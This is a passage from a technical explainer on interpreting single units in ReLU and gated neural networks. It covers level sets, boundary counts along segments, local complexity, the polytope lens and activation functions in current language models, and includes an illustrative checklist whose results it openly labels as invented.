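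The gradients at the three inputs are more informative, because a first-layer unit has the same gradient everywhere. If these gradients differ, the unit weighs the pixels differently around each image. Montúfar and colleagues also plotted these gradients. For other units, they took the gradient at every training image that switched the unit on, then grouped these gradients into four clusters. They drew 20 units at random from each hidden layer after the first and showed the four whose gradients varied most, so a typical unit's gradient probably varies less than those in the published pictures.

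Even opposite gradients don't prove that two areas are separate. At (0.875, 0.625) and (−0.375, −0.125), v has an activation of 0.5 and its gradients are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), yet both points lie on the same closed loop.

In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce tested separateness on a much larger scale. They used an adversarially trained image classifier called ResNet50 and an image generator with 4,096 adjustable variables. For each unit, they first found an image that gave a peak activation. Then they searched for images at a chosen activation level c that were as different as possible from the peak image, by minimising

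|activation − c| − 5 × (perceptual distance from the peak image).

Wang and Ponce compared a local search that started at the peak with a global search that started from a random image. If the level set is in one piece, both should be able to get equally far from the peak. Wang and Ponce ran 792,000 searches, covering 60 units in each of six layers, 11 activation levels, five kinds of search and 40 repetitions. In every layer, the global search got further on average. The ratio of global to local distance was about 1.5 to 1.6 in two middle layers and larger in later ones. They conclude that the level sets are generally in several pieces.

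This conclusion assumes that a local search can explore all of a connected piece. A search that got stuck partway through a piece would give the same ratio. The generator also covers only a small part of the space of images, so two pieces that look separate among the generator's images may join through images it can't produce, just as two areas on a slice may join outside the slice.

Wang and Ponce also drew two-dimensional maps around the peaks of 38,012 units. On these maps, units in later layers more often appeared as a single isolated peak, but the global search suggests that these layers have the most widely separated peaks. Each map is centred on one peak, so it can't show how many others there are.

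For units in the layer before the output, a local search around each peak looked for the nearest and furthest images at a given activation. The furthest it found was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest, so slices through the peak should look similar whichever way they are turned. In middle layers the ratio was much larger, so activation can fall gently in one slice and steeply in another.

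Plotting a unit's level sets in many planes gives a fuller view of how they bend than plotting them in one. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* used 600 planes for each of 100 neurons, all containing the neuron's weight vector. The second axis came from another neuron's weights in 300 of the planes and was random in the other 300, where the level sets curved less. For a deeper ReLU unit, the gradient at a real image can replace the weight vector. A first-layer unit is a good control because its level sets are flat, so any bend in the plot is due to an error in the code.

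### Switches along a line

A straight segment between two real inputs is the simplest path through the full space. The polygon-splitting method also works on a segment, with pieces of the segment in place of polygons, and finds every point where a unit switches. On the segment from (−2, 0.5) to (3, 0.5), for example, the first-layer units switch at x = 0 and x = 0.5, and v switches on at x = −1 and off at x = 1.5.

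As on a slice, if the segment between two points in the region stays inside it, the points are in the same connected part of the region. If the segment leaves the region, that shows only that the region isn't convex. A first-layer unit switches at most once along a segment, so its average number of switches per segment is the fraction of pairs in which it is active at one point and inactive at the other.

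Judging whether a count is high requires a baseline. In January 2019, Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random weights, the average number of linear regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, regardless of how the units are arranged in layers. They then counted regions in MNIST networks along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of five runs. There was about one region per unit before training, and the number fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

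The figure of one per unit depends partly on the choice of lines. An infinite line crosses every first-layer unit's boundary exactly once unless it is parallel to that boundary. The biases also started with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so at the start of training the first-layer units typically switched at a distance of about 0.02 from the all-black image. A digit is about 9 away from that image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. We can learn little from these counts about what happens between two digits.

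*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, September 2026) gives a baseline for how often a unit switches on or off along the segment between any two inputs x₀ and x₁. For a network with normally distributed random weights and biases, its formula is equivalent to an average of θ/π switches per unit, where θ is the angle between the vectors (x₀, k) and (x₁, k). Here k is √(A/B), and A + B‖x‖² is the variance of the pre-activations in the unit's layer at an input x. The result is exact for the first layer and approximate for later layers, where it improves as the layers get wider.

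They tested the formula on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 breast masses. For two layers of 64 units, it predicted 47.1 switches on a segment between two malignant cases and 71.0 between a malignant and a benign one. The measured averages over 50 untrained networks were 46.5 and 70.6. The table shows how the counts changed with training. The segments run between held-out cases, except in the last row, where they run between random points.

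| Segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 | First layer of three | Third layer of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two malignant cases | −24.1% | −27.3% | −7.7% | −48.5% |
| Between two benign cases | −22.5% | −25.9% | −7.6% | −45.1% |
| Between the classes | +18.6% | +15.5% | +7.6% | +30.5% |
| Between random points | −4.3% | −9.2% | 0.0% | −17.7% |

In all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights, the counts fell within each class and rose between the classes. Training therefore moved boundaries out of the classes and into the gap between them, most strongly in the last layer. In nearly every measurement, each switch also put a kink in the network's output, and the few exceptions came from the tolerance of the numerical test.

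The 50 combinations all reuse one dataset, so they don't show that image classifiers behave the same way. The counts are also totals over all units, and a single unit can go against the trend. A claim about one unit should rest on comparing that unit's own counts within and between classes, before and after training.

### Boundaries near the data

Several studies measure how many boundaries pass close to the data. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary of any unit stayed between 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training, where N is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, this is 0.002 to 0.008. A particular unit's boundary is usually much further away, because these figures are for the nearest boundary among all 192 units.

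*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) counts the boundaries in a small neighbourhood of each input and calls this count *local complexity*. The method places 50 points around the input, at a distance r (usually 0.005) in both directions along 25 random perpendicular axes, and runs the network on them. A unit adds one to the count if its pre-activation is positive at some of these points and negative at others.

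This method misses most nearby boundaries when the input has many dimensions, for the same reason that random slices do. With 784 dimensions, the 50 points typically detect a first-layer boundary only if it is within about 0.08r of the input, or 0.0004 at the usual radius. For boundaries in deeper layers, the preceding layers also distort the neighbourhood, although Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for radii up to 0.014 in one convolutional network. The count is useful for comparing stages of training, but for a single unit the distance |z|/‖g‖ is easier to interpret.

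In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, local complexity around the data usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again in a last stage they call *region migration*. SplineCam pictures of an MNIST network show boundaries moving away from the training images and gathering where the predicted class changes. In this network, which has a depth of four and a width of 200, the last fall began after about 10,000 of 100,000 training steps. Around the same time, the network started to resist small input changes chosen to alter its predictions. Slices from step 10,000 and from the end of training would therefore support different readings, so a caption should give the training step.

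Region migration doesn't happen in every network. It was weaker with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's pre-activations during training, and in one ResNet18 the local complexity kept rising. Humayun and colleagues don't know why the migration comes so late.

Patel and Montúfar give a formal definition in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They add a little random noise to every bias and measure the average amount of boundary per unit of volume around the data. The total is approximately a sum over units, which makes it possible to calculate one unit's share. This is the average over the data, and over the noise, of

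‖g(x)‖ × exp(−z(x)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An input counts only if a chain of active units connects the unit to the output. With a fixed σ, multiplying the unit's weights and bias by 10 changes its share without moving its boundary. For a first-layer unit, setting σ to a fixed multiple of ‖w‖ solves this, and the share then estimates how densely the data lie at the boundary.

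A boundary can also move away from the data because of other units. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan and colleagues, November 2026) studies networks in which a few activations grow far larger than the rest. If a unit in the next layer puts enough weight on one of these activations, its pre-activation is far from zero, so small changes to the input don't switch it on or off. Fahradyan and colleagues test this by setting the four or six largest activations to zero and measuring local complexity again.

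| Network | Unchanged | Largest activations removed | Random activations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT (Shakespeare's text) | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

In an MNIST network, removing the dominant activation from the last layer's input raised the number of regions on a slice from 3,083 to 4,558. These results support a causal link, but the intervention also cut the GPT model's accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the higher counts come from a network that no longer works properly. For a single unit, a less disruptive check is whether one activation supplies most of its pre-activation.

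### Whether the boundary has settled

A slice shows a unit at one moment in training, and the unit's boundary may move far in the next step. In *Neural Characteristic Activation Analysis and Geometric Parameterization for ReLU Networks*, Chen and Ge (2023) tracked individual units by the point on each boundary nearest the origin, −bw/‖w‖². When a unit's weights are small, an update about as large as the weights can turn its boundary by any angle up to 180 degrees.

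Chen and Ge observed such turns in a network with ten hidden units and two inputs, trained with a high learning rate. In a network with 100 units and one input, some boundaries jumped by as much as 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) in one step. Many also ended up far from the data, where they were useless. They stabilised the boundaries by training the direction of the weight vector, as a set of angles, separately from the boundary's distance from the origin. With this method, no boundary in the one-input network moved by more than 1 in a single step.

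A large jump in a unit's boundary doesn't always mean a large change in what the network computes. With one input, the boundary is at −b/w, which goes to infinity as w passes through zero, while the activation near the data hardly changes. A better measure of stability is the share of held-out images for which the unit's state differs between two late checkpoints. This is also easy to compute for deeper units, whose boundaries don't have a single direction.

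### A worked checklist for one unit

This example uses a second-layer unit in an MNIST classifier with three layers of 64 units. On a slice through a 3, a 5 and an 8, the unit's response region is closed, surrounds the 8 and fills 30% of the valid area. The proposed reading is that the unit detects eights and responds in one bounded area. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Check | Invented result | What follows |
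|---|---|---|
| On-rate | On for 620 of 10,000 test images: 540 of the 974 eights and 80 of the 9,026 other digits | The unit is on far less often than the slice suggests, and it misses 45% of the eights |
| Strong responses | 110 images reach half the maximum activation, and 108 are eights | Strong responses are more specific than weak ones |
| Distance from the 8 to the boundary | 0.75 by the local gradient, 6.0 on the slice | The boundary is probably eight times closer than it looks |
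| Equal-activation search | Three eights reach an activation of exactly 2; two gradients have a cosine of 0.91, and the third has cosines below 0.4 with both | The unit weighs the pixels differently around the third image |
| Segments between eights that switch it on | 960 of 1,000 stay inside the region; a path search joins 37 of the other 40 pairs | Most of these eights share one piece of the region, but three pairs remain undecided |
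| Switches per segment, before and after training | Between two eights: 0.31 and 0.53. Between an eight and another digit: 0.36 and 0.57 | The boundary cuts through the eights almost as often as it separates them from other digits |
| Median distance from test images to the boundary | 0.4 at step 10,000 and 1.1 at the end | The caption must give the training step |
| Late checkpoints | The unit's state differs for 25 of 10,000 images | The boundary has nearly settled |

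The word "bounded" is wrong whatever the measurements show, because a first layer of 64 units can't enclose a region in a space with 784 inputs. "Detects eights" is also too strong. It would be more accurate to say that the unit responds to about half of the eights and just under 1% of other digits. The next step would be to compare the 540 eights that activate the unit with the 434 that don't. If the first group mostly slants to one side, for example, the unit may respond to slanted strokes that are common in eights, which could be tested with slanted versions of other digits.

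## Whether single units are the right thing to draw

An accurate picture of where one unit responds may still explain little if the unit has no identifiable role. Some researchers therefore describe networks using directions (weighted combinations of the units in a layer) or groups of linear regions instead.

### The case for single units

In a fully connected ReLU network, all the nonlinearity comes from units switching on and off. Each unit has an exact boundary, and removing the unit tests its importance, as with unit 14 of the circle network.

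ReLU also gives units a special status among directions. It acts on each unit separately, so rotating a layer's activations before ReLU generally changes the network's output, even if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Without activation functions, the same rotation would leave the output unchanged, and units would be no different from other directions. Interpretability researchers call axes with this special status a *privileged basis*.

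*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for drawing single units. A language model's hidden units are in fully connected blocks, which alternate with attention blocks that move information between words. Arora and colleagues gave the model Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form, such as "are" over "is". They then replaced the activations of all but a small set of units with each unit's average over the dataset. Keeping about 200 units preserved nearly all of the preference, counting a unit once for each word position where it is used.

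This is about as few as with sparse autoencoders, the most common alternative. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons measured each block's output, where the units are mixed together. Using the activations before mixing made the sets of units about 100 times smaller.

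In a second test, Arora and colleagues asked 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, rescaling a single unit could change the top answer from the capital to the state. But for the Dallas question, their method selected 257 units, from which they picked 23 by hand because those units had especially meaningful descriptions. They concede that such sets are still too large for a person to interpret easily. The results support treating units as building blocks, but not the idea that most units make sense alone.

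### Units with several meanings

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and possibly boats. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

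A plot of the response region can't show whether a unit responds to several unrelated kinds of images, because with hundreds of inputs even a half-space can contain almost any mixture of images. Looking at the images the unit responds to is more useful. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how different these images are by representing a unit's example images as vectors that encode their meaning, splitting them into two clusters and measuring how far the clusters' directions differ.

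One explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. In an example from Black and colleagues, unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each has an activation of 0.8 when it responds, and a later unit computes ReLU(A + B − 1). A clock face gives the later unit a pre-activation of −0.2, so it stays off, but a car wheel gives it 0.6. The later unit therefore detects car wheels, even though both of its inputs also respond to other things. A photograph of a cat with a dog also gives 0.6, so this works only if such combinations are rare.

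A unit's effect also depends on which later units are on. In the example network, v is ReLU(2 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃), and h₃ = ReLU(1 − x − y) is on only at the first input below, where it equals 0.25. Setting h₁ to zero has these effects on v:

| Input | v before | v with h₁ removed |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 1.5 |
| (3, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₁ is on at all three inputs, so its response region doesn't distinguish them. At (3, 0.5), a small change to h₁ would have no effect, but removing h₁ has the largest effect in the table. A picture of h₁ meant to explain the output therefore also needs to show the boundaries of later units.

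### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues proposed groups of neighbouring linear regions as the basic element of description. They called this approach the *polytope lens*, because the regions are polytopes. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one unit, so the network usually computes similar functions on them, unless that unit has unusually large weights. Inputs with similar meanings might therefore lie in nearby regions. Black and colleagues measured the distance between two regions as the *Hamming distance* between their activation patterns, which is the number of units whose states differ.

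The researchers' regions lie in the space of activations that enter a hidden layer, rather than in the space of images or text. For one late layer of InceptionV1, this space has 40,768 dimensions. The researchers tested three predictions.

The first was that a polysemantic direction passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Most clusters appeared to have one meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Clustering GPT-2's activation patterns by Hamming distance also produced recognisable clusters, including one for "http" and "https" and one for groups of patients in medical trials.

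These clusters show that similar inputs have similar activations, which the directions view also predicts. A harder test would be to check whether the different meanings of one polysemantic unit fall in different groups of regions. Black and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 small, and found that these largely had single meanings too. This result supports the directions view at least as much as the regions view.

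The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between classes than within them. To estimate this density for a pair of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the two patterns by the distance between the two activation vectors. This measure resembles local complexity, but it covers the whole gap between two points. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it was larger in layers closer to the output. In an untrained network, density was not lower within classes.

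The third prediction was that if a direction keeps its meaning only within a group of regions, multiplying an activation vector by a growing number should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. Scaling did change predictions, for example from cougar to cheetah, but many of the changes happened far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin. Black and colleagues found such a "shell" of dense boundaries in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. They consider the scaling prediction only partly supported.

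They suspect that the shell comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but an untrained network has just as many dimensions. Biases may explain it more simply. If we multiply an activation vector a by a positive number t, the pre-activation of a unit in the next layer is t(w·a) + b, so the unit switches at t = −b/(w·a) if that value is positive. When the bias is smaller in magnitude than the weighted sum w·a, any switch happens between the origin and a. If all biases are zero, as they often are before training, scaling never switches any unit in any layer. The shell could therefore be only a result of training changing the biases.

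### Would a random network look the same?

In an online discussion of the work, one reader objected that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its inputs into polytopes, so the existence of these regions explains nothing about what a network has learned. The reader also pointed out that language models rescale their activation vectors before each block. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but can move it into a different region, so training might favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

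Earlier in the same exchange, Black and colleagues had agreed that rescaling might have this effect. They argued that directions and regions can both be meaningful, and that regions matter only for what a purely linear model can't explain. If every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are cones, so scaling a vector never takes it out of its region.

This reply defends the idea but doesn't answer the objection. Answering it requires a comparison with untrained networks. The density experiment is the best answer in the paper because it includes that comparison. But the untrained network gave nearly the same output for every input, perhaps because of its normalisation layers, so the comparison may not be fair. Özkan and Hirsch's later counts of switches on breast cancer data are stronger evidence because they compare the same networks before and after training. But those counts show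 only that training moves boundaries, not that groups of regions explain a network better than units or directions do.

A more decisive experiment would start with a direction that has a known effect, such as raising the score for "cougar", and add the same amount of it to many activation vectors. The effect will fail for some of them. If the Hamming distance between their activation patterns and those of the vectors where it works predicts these failures better than ordinary distance does, the regions contain information that directions do not. As a control, the prediction should fail when the patterns come from a random network of the same design.

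Work since 2025 has revived regions in other forms. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions of variation. Moving an activation towards a centre usually steered the model's text better than using a sparse autoencoder feature, typically with about twice the score for coherence and relevance. This supports describing activations locally, but the clouds follow where the data lie and don't use any unit's boundaries.

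*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines concepts using the regions of the final layer where a particular word scores highest. These regions have exact flat boundaries in any language model with a linear last step. The paper compares this definition with two earlier ones by testing how well a linear classifier separates animals from plants. In Phi-2, the error was 11.1% with regions and 12.1% with the better alternative. In Gemma 2 2B, regions did worse, with an error of 10.8% against 8.7%. Randomly mixing the two categories raised the errors to about 50%, so the classifier does not separate arbitrary groups this well.

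The case for single units has grown stronger since 2022, but the original claim about ReLU polytopes remains largely untested in current language models, most of which no longer have such polytopes.

### Which activations current models use

The original transformer used ReLU. GELU, a smooth alternative, became standard with BERT and GPT-2 (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026). Gated units have since largely replaced both. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used type is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) also lists DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, a similar gated unit.

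The main exception is *squared ReLU*, max(0, z)². NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses it. The models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) very probably do too, because NVIDIA built them from Nemotron 3 weights. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in a Nemotron-style architecture and recommends SwiGLU, which had a net advantage of 15–20% despite being up to 5% slower.

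### What smooth and gated units look like

GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Activation function | z = −2 | z = −0.1 | z = 0.1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 4 |
| GELU | −0.046 | −0.046 | 0.054 | 1.95 |
| Swish | −0.238 | −0.048 | 0.052 | 1.76 |

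A unit with squared ReLU still outputs zero on one side of an exact boundary, but boundaries after the first layer can be curved. If the first layer of the example network used squared ReLU, the boundary of v near (1, 1) would be an arc of the circle x² + y² = 2. The arc would join the line x = √2 at (√2, 0) without a corner. The polygon-splitting method doesn't work with curved boundaries, but grid sampling still does.

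A GELU or Swish unit has no side where its output is always zero. The output changes gradually across z = 0, so the figure has to show a series of level sets. When z is negative, one activation value can correspond to two separate parallel lines, as the GELU row shows for z = −2 and z = −0.1. Contours of z avoid this ambiguity. Any shaded "response region" depends on a chosen threshold, which belongs in the caption.

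A SwiGLU unit has two weight vectors and computes

Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x).

If w_gate·x is 2, the activation is 3.52 when w_in·x is 2 and −3.52 when w_in·x is −2. If w_gate·x is −2, the activations for the same two values of w_in·x are −0.48 and 0.48. The activation is therefore positive on two opposite wedges, and any path between them must pass through points where it is zero. This region is in two pieces even in the full input space, unlike the half-space of a first-layer ReLU unit.

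Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, warn against treating Swish as essentially ReLU, because they found units whose weakly negative gate values clearly mattered. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate values made trained models worse. A plot that shows only the sign of the activation would not distinguish large positive values from small ones, so it also needs contours at high levels.

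Gated units have one advantage for drawing. Without biases, a unit's activation depends only on w_gate·x and w_in·x, so a single plot with these two numbers as axes describes the unit completely. Unlike most slices, this plot can show every input to the block as a dot with the correct colour. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two weight vectors are roughly perpendicular for many units, so dividing each axis by the length of its weight vector often leaves distances only slightly distorted.

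### Whether splines bring the regions back

A *spline* is a function made of simple pieces, and a ReLU is a spline with two affine pieces, 0 and z. Black and colleagues describe an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk that replaces each on/off entry in the activation pattern with a number between 0 and 1. Swish fits this exactly because it is a weighted average of 0 and z, with weight 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on z. The weight is 0.88 at z = 2 and 0.48 at z = −0.1. These weights describe the network at any one input, but they change continuously from input to input, so there are no regions with edges to draw.

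Arora and colleagues use a related trick to find important units. They hold the Swish weight fixed at its value for one input, which makes the unit linear in z for that calculation. They then test the selected units in the original model.

Ma and Wolfinger instead replace each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that approximates it. This restores polytopes, but they belong to the approximation. A closer approximation generally needs more pieces, which create more regions, so neither the number of regions nor the position of a particular boundary is a property of the original model. The approximation is also guaranteed only for the inputs in a chosen dataset, not for the space between them that a slice would show.

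Attention adds another difficulty, because a picture of the regions for one word can stay fixed while the surrounding text changes which region the word's vector falls in. When the input is a single word, an attention block is linear, and the approximated model has ordinary linear regions. When there are more words, the others shift the vector before each fully connected block, by an amount that depends on all of them. Ma and Wolfinger treat this shift as a jump from one region to another.
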